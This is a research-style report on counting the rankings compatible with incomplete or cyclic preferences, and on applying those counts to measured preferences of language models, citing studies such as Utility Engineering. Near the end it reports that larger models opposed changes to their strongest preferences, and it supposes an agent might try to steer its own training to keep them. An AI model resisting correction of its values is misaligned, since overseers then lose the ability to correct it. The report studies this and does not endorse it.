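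The bound then did not improve for three decades because the conjecture is false when there are infinitely many options. Suppose an agent prefers each option in a line to all the later ones except the next, with which it has a gap. A completion can swap neighbours, as long as no option takes part in two swaps. For 20 options there are 10,946 completions. The top two options are swapped in 4,181 of them, or 38 per cent, but the middle two are swapped in only 3,025, or 27.6 per cent. In a line that is infinite in both directions, the share is exactly (5 − √5)/10 for every neighbouring pair. Any proof that works equally well for infinite relations therefore cannot establish a higher bound than this.

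Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture*, found the first general improvement since 1995. They divide finite partial orders into three classes:

- If every option has only a few gaps, they look near the option whose average rank differs most from its place in the list of average ranks. This finds the better-balanced pairs near the ends of the line in the example above.
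- If the width is large, they show that the balance constant is above 0.367, so the conjecture holds.
- If the width is small but some option has many gaps, an earlier theorem gives a pair close to one half.

The improvement in the first class shrinks quickly as the number of gaps per option grows. The overall improvement is "microscopically small", and the paper does not calculate it.

Kahn and Saks also conjectured that the balance constant approaches 1/2 as the width grows. Aires and Kahn (2025) proved this in *Balancing Extensions in Posets of Large Width* for widths that grow in proportion to the number of options, and Aires (2026) removed that restriction in *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture*. Together with *Variance vs. range for linear extensions* (Aires and Kahn, 2025), the result implies that if even one option has enough gaps, some question splits the agent's completions almost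 in half. So in any counterexample to the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, every option has fewer gaps than some fixed limit.

Computer searches support the conjecture for small relations. Gupta (2026), in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, checked all 1.34 trillion partial orders on 14 options, not counting renamings of the options as different orders. None has a balance constant below 1/3. The 128 with a balance constant of exactly 1/3 are all stacks of single options and copies of Ana's three-option pattern. The next smallest value is 37/106, or about 0.349. Sah (2018), in *Improving the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture for Width Two Posets*, proved that every partial order of width two that is not such a stack has a balance constant of at least 0.3388.

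### How fast good questions shrink the count

Suppose we can always find a question whose less helpful answer leaves at most a fraction r of the completions. After k questions, at most rᵏN of the N completions remain, so we need at most log N / log(1/r) questions to narrow them to one. With r = 2/3, that is about 1.71 log₂ N questions.

Marcin Peczarski's Gold Partition Conjecture would give a better rate. Let t₀ be the current number of completions, and t₁ and t₂ the numbers left after one and two questions. The conjecture is that we can always choose two questions in advance so that t₀ ≥ t₁ + t₂ whatever the answers are. Let φ ≈ 1.618 be the golden ratio, which satisfies 1/φ + 1/φ² = 1. Then either the first question would reduce the count by a factor of at least φ, or the two together would reduce it by at least φ², since otherwise t₁ + t₂ would exceed t₀. So log N / log φ questions would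 be enough, or about 1.44 per bit. Gupta verified this conjecture too for up to 14 options.

| Guarantee | Status | Questions per bit, at most | For the 29 completions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance constant of 3/11 | proved in 1984 | 2.18 | 10 |
| Balance constant of 0.276 | proved in 1995 | 2.14 | 10 |
| Balance constant of 1/3 | holds for up to 14 options | 1.71 | 8 |
| Gold Partition | holds for up to 14 options | 1.44 | 6 |

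Narrowing the 29 completions to one does take six questions, so the last bound is exact here. For some agents, the number of questions needed never gets close to one per bit. Seven copies of Ana's pattern, stacked so that everything in one is better than everything in the next, have 3⁷ = 2,187 completions, or 11.1 bits. Each copy can take two questions, so all seven may take 14.

These guarantees apply to the completions of a single partial order, so they don't cover a set such as the 49, which combines the completions of five relations. Comparing a with c still happens to split that set almost evenly.

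Finding the best question requires calculating, for each pair of options, the share of completions that rank one above the other, which is as hard as counting the completions. In practice, one can estimate these shares from a random sample of completions. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of each share is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is accurate enough to choose a question.

### What the 49 orders agree on

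An agent's top choice can be settled even when the count is large. An agent that prefers one option to 19 others, and has no other preferences, has 19! completions (56.8 bits), but all of them rank that option first. So we also need to know what the completions have in common.

The *pairwise share* of x over y is the fraction of the orders that rank x above y. The *average rank* of x is its mean position, where 1 is best, and equals 1 plus the sum of the other options' pairwise shares over x. *On the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* (2017) gives the pairwise counts for a six-option example as a matrix, and the table below does the same for the 49 orders. Each entry is the number of orders that rank the row's option above the column's.

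| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | First place | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 49 | 25 | 39 | 28 | 31 | 37 | 15 | 2.73 |
| b | 0 | – | 20 | 25 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5.47 |
| c | 24 | 29 | – | 49 | 45 | 39 | 33 | 24 | 2.53 |
| d | 10 | 24 | 0 | – | 12 | 18 | 21 | 0 | 5.27 |
| e | 21 | 33 | 4 | 37 | – | 43 | 37 | 3 | 3.43 |
| f | 18 | 39 | 10 | 31 | 6 | – | 43 | 4 | 4.00 |
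| g | 12 | 45 | 16 | 28 | 12 | 6 | – | 3 | 4.57 |

Only five of the seven options ever come first. We measure an uneven split in bits by its entropy, the sum of p log₂(1/p) over the shares p. The entropy of the first places is 1.8 bits, compared with 2.8 bits if all seven options were equally likely. So if the agent only has to choose one option, much less than the full 5.6 bits is open. Asking whether a or c ranks higher settles the choice in 24 of the 49 cases, because c comes first in every order that ranks it above a. In the others, at most four questions settle it.

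The columns of the table give different winners. Option c has the most first places and the best average rank, but a beats every other option, including c, by a majority. The majorities give the order a, c, e, f, g, b, d, while the average ranks give c, a, e, f, g, d, b. Since 25 orders rank a above c and 24 rank c above a, reporting only one of them as the likely favourite would be misleading.

Majorities of completions may not produce a ranking. A partial order has no cycles, but x can be above y in most of its completions, y above z in most, and z above x in most. Gupta's tables include five partial orders on nine options with such a cycle. On 14 options, about 3.6 in every 10,000 partial orders have one, and the longest cycle has eight options. Average ranks can tie but never form a cycle, so they are the safer summary. Harris suggests using them to rank consumer products or athletes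 when some pairs have never been compared. However, calculating average ranks exactly is as hard as counting the completions.

Only two pairs are settled in all 49 orders, a ≻ b and c ≻ d. For a partial order, the pairs settled in all completions are the original preferences, so listing them loses no information. Here, reporting only the settled pairs would make the agent look far less decided than it is, because the relation with only those two preferences has 1,260 completions. No list of settled pairs can express that each of the 49 orders reverses at most one comparison in the cycle.

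### How far apart the orders are

Kendall–tau distance, the number of pairs that two orders rank oppositely, can also measure how spread out a set of orders is. If we draw two orders independently from a set, a pair with pairwise share p contributes 2p(1 − p) to their expected distance. Adding this up over the 21 pairs gives 7.1 for the 49 orders, compared with 10.5 for all 5,040 orders of seven options. The order given by the majorities is the closest to the 49 on average, at a mean distance of 5.4.

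The largest distance between two orders is 15, for example between a, f, g, b, c, e, d and c, d, e, f, g, a, b. Two ways of breaking the cycle disagree about at most six of its ten pairs, a and d can each change places with at most four members of the cycle, and a and d can change places with each other, so the maximum is 6 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 15. For a general partial order, Chan and Pak report that the distance between two given completions is easy to calculate, but finding the largest distance between any two is NP-hard.

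The distance is independent of the count. A set containing only an order and its reverse has 1 bit open, but the two orders differ on every pair. The distance also affects sampling. If two of the 49 orders break the cycle in different places, they differ on at least four pairs, so a random walk that swaps neighbours would sample only the orders that break the cycle in the same place as its starting point.

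### The effect of weighting

The shares so far weight all 49 orders equally, but 29 of them come from giving up b ≻ c. If we instead treat the five ways of breaking the cycle as equally likely, and the orders within each way as equally likely, a comes first 45 per cent of the time and c 17 per cent. The pairwise share of a over c rises from 51 to 83 per cent.

A third weighting fits an agent that gives up one comparison at random and then builds its ranking from the top, each time choosing at random among the options that no other remaining option beats.

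| First place | Orders equally likely | Ways of breaking the cycle equally likely | Cycle broken at random, then ranked from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 31% | 45% | 60% |
| c | 49% | 17% | 10% |
| e | 6% | 15% | 10% |
| f | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| g | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Entropy | 1.8 bits | 2.1 bits | 1.8 bits |

The first and last columns have almost the same entropy but different favourites, so you cannot tell from the number of bits which weighting someone used.

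One argument for weighting the orders equally assumes that the agent already has a ranking and that its comparisons report it imperfectly. Suppose every ranking is equally likely initially, and each of the seven comparisons is wrong with the same small probability, independently of the others. Each of the 49 orders requires exactly one error, so they are all equally probable given the comparisons. Orders that require two or more errors also keep some probability. Equal weights also don't depend on the names of the options, and random samplers for completions produce them without adjustment.

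The argument fails if the agent has no ranking yet and its preferences will change step by step. Uniform weights are then a guess about how they will change, and most processes don't produce uniform weights. This is true even for Ana, who has no cycle. Suppose she picks one of her two gaps at random and tosses a coin to fill it, then does the same with the other gap if it is still open. She ends up with (S⁺, S, H) with probability 3/8, (H, S⁺, S) with probability 3/8, and (S⁺, H, S) with probability 1/4. The last order is less likely because she can reach it only by filling both gaps separately.

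The choice therefore depends on whether we are trying to recover a ranking or predict how one will form. When that is unclear, we can still draw the conclusions that hold under any weighting of the 49 orders: a is better than b, c is better than d, and neither b nor d comes first. Knowing how strong the preferences are would help more than a better argument about weights, since learning that b ≻ c is the weakest comparison in the cycle reduces the 49 orders to 29.

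### The effect of dividing up the options

A count also depends on what we list as separate options. Suppose we split d into two versions, d₁ and d₂, that differ in some detail. The agent prefers c to both and has no preference between them. The number of minimum-edit orders rises from 49 to 268. Nothing has changed between a and c, but c now comes first in 63 per cent of the orders, up from 49 per cent, and a is above c in only 37 per cent. Orders that put c near the top have more places for the extra option, so their number grows by a larger factor. If we weight the five ways of breaking the cycle equally, the split hardly matters, and a still comes first 45 per cent of the time.

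Splitting an option inside the cycle has a greater effect. Suppose we replace b with b₁ and b₂, each of which relates to the other options as b did. To break the cycle next to b, the agent now has to give up two comparisons, one for each version, while one is still enough elsewhere. Under the minimum-edit rule, the agent therefore no longer gives up g ≻ b or b ≻ c. The count falls to 32, and c, which came first most often before the split, never comes first.

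We could give each version's comparisons half the strength of the others. This brings back the lost orders, but it also allows orders such as a, b₁, c, e, f, g, b₂, d, which put two nearly identical options near opposite ends. niplav considers an agent whose understanding of the world changes so that one option becomes several, or several become one, and suggests applying the repair method again afterwards. The example shows that the agent's favourite may then change, even if it has no new preferences among the original options.

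Options the agent has never compared with anything are less harmful, though they inflate the count. One such option multiplies the 49 orders by eight, because it can go in any of eight positions in each. The pairwise shares among the original seven options stay the same. With ten such options, the open part grows from 5.6 to 41.7 bits, while the settled part stays at 6.7 bits. Adding an option the agent ranks below all the others instead leaves the open part at 5.6 bits and adds 3 bits to the settled part. So the choice of which options to add can make the same agent look more or less decided, and reporting the settled bits as a percentage does not prevent this.

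Adding gambles has a similar effect. Without b ≻ c, the ranking of the seven options has 4.9 bits open. If the agent must also use some utility function to rank every even-odds gamble between two of them, there are 3,117,442 possible rankings, or 21.6 bits. An agent that will never face such a gamble does not need to settle the extra 16.7 bits.

What to count depends on the decision the agent faces. If it has to choose one of seven holidays and only five can rank first, there are five possible outcomes. The number of complete rankings matters only if the agent will use the whole ranking, for instance because it doesn't yet know which of the seven will be available.

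### What to report with a count

Anyone who publishes a count of this kind should state:

- the options, including how finely the list divides them, whether it contains gambles, and which decision it serves
- the rule for repairing cycles, the strengths of the comparisons, and the treatment of ties
- the count itself, the total number of orders without any preferences, and both in bits
- the weighting of the orders, with the results under at least one other reasonable weighting
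- the share of first places for each option, or the shares of whatever outcomes matter for the decision
- the pairs that every order settles, and the pairwise shares or average ranks for the rest
- for estimates from samples, the number of samples and the likely error.

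## Applying the counts to the preferences of AI systems

Under the minimum-edit rule, the seven-option agent could settle on any of 49 rankings, but it may never settle on one. A common argument in AI safety implies that capable AI systems will settle on one. It holds that others can exploit an agent whose preferences are incomplete or cyclic, so an agent that pursues its goals well will end up with preferences that a utility function can represent. If this is right, a count of completions measures how many goals such an agent could have.

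### Whether exploitation rules out gaps

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Johan Gustafsson gives the most extensive version of the argument. In a 2022 book, he uses a money pump to defend completeness, then relies on completeness to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence.

His money pump for completeness has the same form as the one Martin Peterson used against prospectism. Ana swaps S⁺ for H and then H for S, which leaves her worse off. She can refuse either swap without acting against her preferences, unlike Mr Jones, whose preferences require him to accept every trade.

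Elliott Thornley drew on this difference in 2023 when he argued that an agent with gaps can follow the rule of never accepting an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Under this rule, Ana may swap S⁺ for H, but she will not then swap H for S. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, the rule never makes it act against a preference. Suppose the rule forbids x because the agent earlier turned down a better option, y, and the only other option left, z, is worse than x. Then z is also worse than y, so both remaining options are worse than y. An agent that planned ahead would not have got into this position.

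The threat of exploitation therefore gives the seven-option agent a reason to break its cycle, but not to complete its preferences. It can break the cycle by giving up any one of five comparisons, which leaves five possible acyclic sets of preferences, all incomplete. The figure of 49 applies only if something else makes the agent rank every pair of options.

#### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen proved more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable among those still open to it, and picks any that was not worse than another of these at an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result covers agents that replan at every step and agents that reason backwards from the end, and it extends to choices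 under uncertainty.

The proofs require only Suzumura's condition, not transitivity. The weaker assumption doesn't change a count, because a relation that satisfies the condition has the same completions as its transitive closure.

One worry is that an agent following the rule will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, because each option it turns down restricts its later choices. Petersen argues that this worry confuses what the agent may choose with what it does choose. A mule that cannot compare hay with water picks a direction at random. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will stop, but it has not acquired a preference.

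A commenter on the post replied that behaviour is what matters for safety. On this view, the agent picks one of several plans at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If the commenter is right, the agent's preferences remain incomplete, but the count still gives some indication of how much its behaviour might vary between runs.

Petersen also gives a limit on how far the gaps can close in practice when unexpected new options appear. Suppose that preferences are transitive, chance plays no part, and the options fall into groups, where the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same group. Then the agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. Ana's groups are {S⁺, S} and {H}, so her choice between S⁺ and H stays open however many other choices she faces.

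Without ties, preferences of this kind form separate chains, and the interleaving formula gives the exact number of completions. The limit does not apply to the seven-option agent, even after it gives up b ≻ c. It can then compare a with b and b with c, but not a with c, so its options do not divide into such groups.

#### Completing preferences by contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with preference gaps have an incentive to fill those gaps even if nobody exploits the agents. They model such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any trade. In their example, the two of them share a pizza, and someone occasionally offers to replace it with another. Both rank sausage first and cheese last. In between, John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom.

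Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the committee has gaps between anchovy and each of the other two. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract in which each gives up one veto. If one swap would then happen more often than the other, they can let a random draw decide whether the veto on the more frequent swap lapses. With the right probability, anchovy is as likely as before, pepperoni is more likely, and mushroom is less likely.

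The three middle pizzas have the same pattern as Ana's holidays, with pepperoni as S⁺, mushroom as S and anchovy as H. The contract can produce only one of the three completions as a strict ranking, pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom, because no draw puts anchovy above pepperoni or below mushroom. If the draw preserves one veto, a gap remains between anchovy and one of the other two, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as a tie. When Ana filled her gaps by tossing coins, the equivalent ranking of her holidays, S⁺, H, S, was the least likely of the three.

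For larger sets of options, Wentworth and Lorell leave open which completion results and describe the choice as a bargaining problem. They also list weak points in the argument: the members have to agree on which offers are likely, and they ignore the future when they trade but take it into account when they sign the contract.

The argument also assumes that the committee refuses any swap across a gap, but an agent with Petersen's rule can accept one. If it knows that someone will offer anchovy and then pepperoni, it cannot keep mushroom, because another available plan leads to something better. It therefore avoids this loss without a contract. The case for completing preferences is stronger for groups with vetoes than for single agents that can plan ahead.

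### Measured preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 language models from 2023 and 2024. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They generally repeated each question ten times and also asked it with the outcomes in the opposite order.

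The measure of completeness was the average confidence of a model's choices, which is high if it picks the same outcome nearly every time. The measure of transitivity was the estimated probability that a random triple of outcomes forms a cycle. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were more confident and had fewer cycles. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a model that decides every pair by tossing a coin.

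We can infer little about the number of repairs from these figures. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. If 1 per cent of the triples were cycles, a total order would have to reverse at least 416 comparisons, because each comparison belongs to only 498 triples. But a much lower rate of cycles could still allow a huge number of Slater orders. Suppose a model ranks 498 of the outcomes in 166 layers of three, with a cycle inside each layer, and puts the other two at the bottom. Fewer than one triple in 100,000 is then a cycle, but there are 3¹⁶⁶, or about 10⁷⁹, Slater orders. These orders are very similar, since they differ only within the layers. Specifying one of them takes about 263 bits, compared with 3,767 if there were no preferences to constrain the order.

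High confidence is also an imperfect measure of completeness, because an agent that does not rank two options may still pick the same one every time out of habit. Mazeika and colleagues add that decisiveness alone does not show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements".

#### Indifference or a gap

For certain pairs, some models always answered "A" and others always answered "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they must choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and utility models then predicted the other answers much better.

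GPT-4o, for example, always answered "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000, whichever option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. These changes in the amount are too large for the improvement test to separate a tie from a gap, because an agent with a gap between a car and $3,000 would probably also prefer $10,000 to the car. A better test would offer $3,100 against the car. If the model still answered "A" in both orders, and preferred $3,100 to $3,000, its preferences would have a gap and not a tie.

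*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises forced choices more generally, because they can make a rational agent with incomparable options look irrational. Ana, for example, always picks S⁺ over S. Suppose she tosses a coin each time she has to choose between H and either of them. A quarter of the time, she will pick H over S⁺ and S over H, which gives the cycle S⁺ ≻ S ≻ H ≻ S⁺. The cycle has three Slater orders and her actual preferences have three completions, but the Slater order S, H, S⁺ reverses her only real preference. Asking her many times would fix this, because her answers about H would split evenly.

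#### Later studies of cycles

Two 2026 studies found more inconsistency, although neither repeated the same experiment. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, with four wordings.

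The three researchers tested whether each model's answers satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it picks x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Nearly every combination of model and task violated the condition by more than chance could explain. The violations remained when the researchers looked only at answers to a single wording and order.

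This condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. A model that picks x over y 80 per cent of the time, y over z 80 per cent, and x over z 70 per cent violates it, but still ranks x above y and y above z. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can also violate the condition, because it gives each option its own amount of noise. Suppose three options have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The first then beats the second nearly every time, but beats the third only 58 per cent of the time. So an AI system that fails the test may still have a single ranking, as long as the noise differs between options.

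A cycle in the majorities is stronger evidence, provided it is not due to chance. The model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. This cycle has three Slater orders, but only two of them keep the last choice, which was a strong one.

Chawla, Thompson and Young use a model that recovers up to five rankings from pooled answers. It often predicted answers about new pairs better than a single ranking did. On the sacrifice task, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 may be too low, since it is close to the maximum, and the method was less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data.

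Some of the mixtures have nothing to do with values. In two of the rankings that the researchers recovered for DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver is the third-largest American city, while in the most common ranking it is 41st. A cycle among moral choices could likewise come from confusion about the options rather than conflicting goals.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5 when the models judged which of two long answers to a question was better. These rates are not directly comparable with those for the 500 outcomes, because the study treats some triples as untestable. They also concern the quality of other people's answers, not what the models want.

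#### Sensitivity to wording

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different wordings and option labels, and after long passages of unrelated programming text. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions.

However, two highly correlated rankings can still have many compromises. If two equally weighted wordings led to rankings of the 500 outcomes that differed only by swaps within 250 separate pairs of neighbours, as in the earlier example with 20 options, the rank correlation would be 0.99998. There would still be 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, Kemeny rankings.

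### How a fitted utility function hides gaps and cycles

Most studies summarise an AI model's choices by fitting a score to each option. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of picking x over y depends only on the difference between their scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that such a model, like any utility function, cannot represent a cycle. The average utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted cannot represent one either.

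Fitting scores to cyclic choices makes the cycle look like indifference, as it did with HodgeRank. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal and predict an even split for every pair. Three options that the model finds equally good, or three that it cannot compare and picks between at random, would get the same scores. Only the quality of the fit distinguishes the cycle from these cases, so one should report it with the scores.

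*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes one alternative that can represent cycles, the General Preference Model. It scores each pair of options instead of each option, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Swapping the two options in a pair changes only the sign of the score.

The way researchers select pairs can also hide cycles. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the 124,750 pairs. They started with a random selection, fitted utilities, and then asked mostly about pairs with similar utilities that they had sampled less often. This places close neighbours efficiently, but it can miss a model that prefers its lowest-ranked outcome to its highest. An optional last step fills in missing pairs with the fitted utility model's predictions if these are confident enough. A search for cycles in the completed data would then find too few, because the predictions are always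 transitive.

### Making a count from published answers

None of these studies reports how many completions, Slater orders or Kemeny rankings a language model's answers allow. niplav counts minimum-edit orders, but for abstract relations rather than measured preferences. One could make such a count from data like the 50-item comparisons as follows.

1. Choose data in which the researchers asked about every pair. Otherwise, treat the missing pairs separately, since a pair that nobody asked about is not a gap.
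2. Decide which answers show a preference. Suppose each pair has 20 answers, ten in each order. If a model picks at random, at least 15 of the 20 answers will favour the same option for about 4 per cent of pairs. Among the 1,225 pairs of 50 items, that would create about 51 false preferences. Requiring 17 answers reduces this to about three.
3. Decide how to treat the remaining pairs. Where possible, test for ties by slightly improving one of the options. Treating all of these pairs as ties often leads to contradictions, because x may be nearly level with y, and y with z, while the model clearly prefers x to z. Gaps do not cause this problem.
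4. Look for cycles and count. If there are none, count the completions. If every pair has a preference, count the Slater orders, splitting the options into layers first. If there are both gaps and cycles, find all the smallest sets of comparisons whose removal leaves no cycle, and add up the completions for each.
5. Repeat the count with other thresholds, for each wording separately, and with random resamples of the answers. Then report the results with the details listed in the previous section.

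One could avoid setting a threshold by using the answers as preference strengths and counting Kemeny rankings. But with thousands of answers, two orders rarely have exactly the same total, so the count will often be 1. A count of 1 would not show that the model has a definite ranking, because asking the same questions again might produce a different best order. It would be more useful to count the orders whose total is within the likely sampling error of the best one.

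If an AI system's answers come from a mixture of rankings, the weighted rankings that a mixture model recovers may be better candidates than the Slater orders of the pooled answers for what a more consistent version of the system would adopt.

### Compatible goals and reachable goals

A count includes every ranking compatible with an agent's present preferences under a given rule, whether or not the agent could reach that ranking through training or reflection. It does not measure how likely each ranking is. In the pizza contract example, three strict rankings are compatible with the committee's preferences, but the contract can lead to only one.

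The process that fills gaps in a model's preferences can favour a few outcomes even if the number of possible completions is enormous. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of more capable models were more similar to one another, even across different model families, and suggest that this is because developers train the models on overlapping data. If so, models with many gaps might all fill them in much the same way, and the number of completions would greatly overstate how much their goals will differ.

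The count gives an upper limit on the number of outcomes if the process follows the rule. If the seven-option agent always ends up with one of its 49 minimum-edit orders, the outcome has at most 5.6 bits of uncertainty, and none if the process always leads to the same order. To find out how much the outcomes vary, we would have to run the process several times with different random choices. If 20 independent runs all ended in the same ranking, that would be good evidence that the process nearly always leads there, however many other rankings are compatible. A ranking with a probability of 86 per cent or less would come up in all 20 runs at most about 5 per cent of the time.

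A small count limits the outcomes only if the process that completes the agent's preferences keeps its starting comparisons. For example, an agent with a total order of seven options has one completion. But if training can reverse up to two of the 21 comparisons, it can produce any of 27 rankings, and if it can reverse up to three, any of 76.

Training can also replace preferences on a larger scale. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to match the votes of a simulated assembly of six citizens, played by another model and given profiles from US census data. They report that this reduced political bias and that the effect carried over to new questions. The model's original comparisons did not limit the outcome, because the training targets came from the assembly.

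Agents may have preferences about this process too. In the same study, the researchers asked models to compare outcomes in which their own preferences would change. Larger models were more opposed to reversing the preferences they held most strongly. An agent that could influence its own training might therefore try to keep its starting comparisons, which would make the count more informative. But the researchers note that these results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

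### Different preferences behind the same behaviour

Every count in this report starts from a list of preferences, but we observe only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour does not determine its preferences. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given behaviour.

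The usual response would be to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They give three:

- The agent wants nothing in particular, and its planner ignores rewards.
- The agent's only reward is for doing exactly what it does in each situation, and it plans perfectly.
- The agent's only reward is for doing anything else, and it always picks the worst action.

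Each of these is only slightly more complicated to describe than the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is more complicated. Even with a realistic account, reversing the signs of both the goals and the planner gives an opposite account that is about equally simple.

These readings can change the count. If we take the seven choices in our example at face value, there are 49 minimum-edit orders. If the agent always picks the option it likes less, there are also 49, each the reverse of one of those. If it has no preferences and its choices come from a fixed habit, all 5,040 orders are possible. If it cares only about giving a particular answer to a particular question, the options are the 14 question-and-answer pairs. The seven choices then form no cycle, and there are 14!/2⁷ = 681,080,400 completions.

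We therefore need an assumption about how the agent chooses that we cannot infer from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People usually agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they seem to share many such assumptions, but these may not apply to language models. One such assumption is that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference. The better fit after averaging supports this, but the model might instead have a gap in its preferences, or a bias towards "A" that hides a weak preference.

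The theorem allows any planner, but in practice we can often consider only a few plausible ones. According to niplav, Owain Evans and colleagues assumed that an agent might discount the future hyperbolically or have false beliefs, and then inferred its preferences and biases together. Their results were similar to people's estimates of the agent's preferences.

Looking inside a model might also help, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activations, and for the largest models these did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. But the training data were the same forced choices, so this method also assumes that the choices express preferences. An independent check would need other evidence of what the model is trying to achieve.
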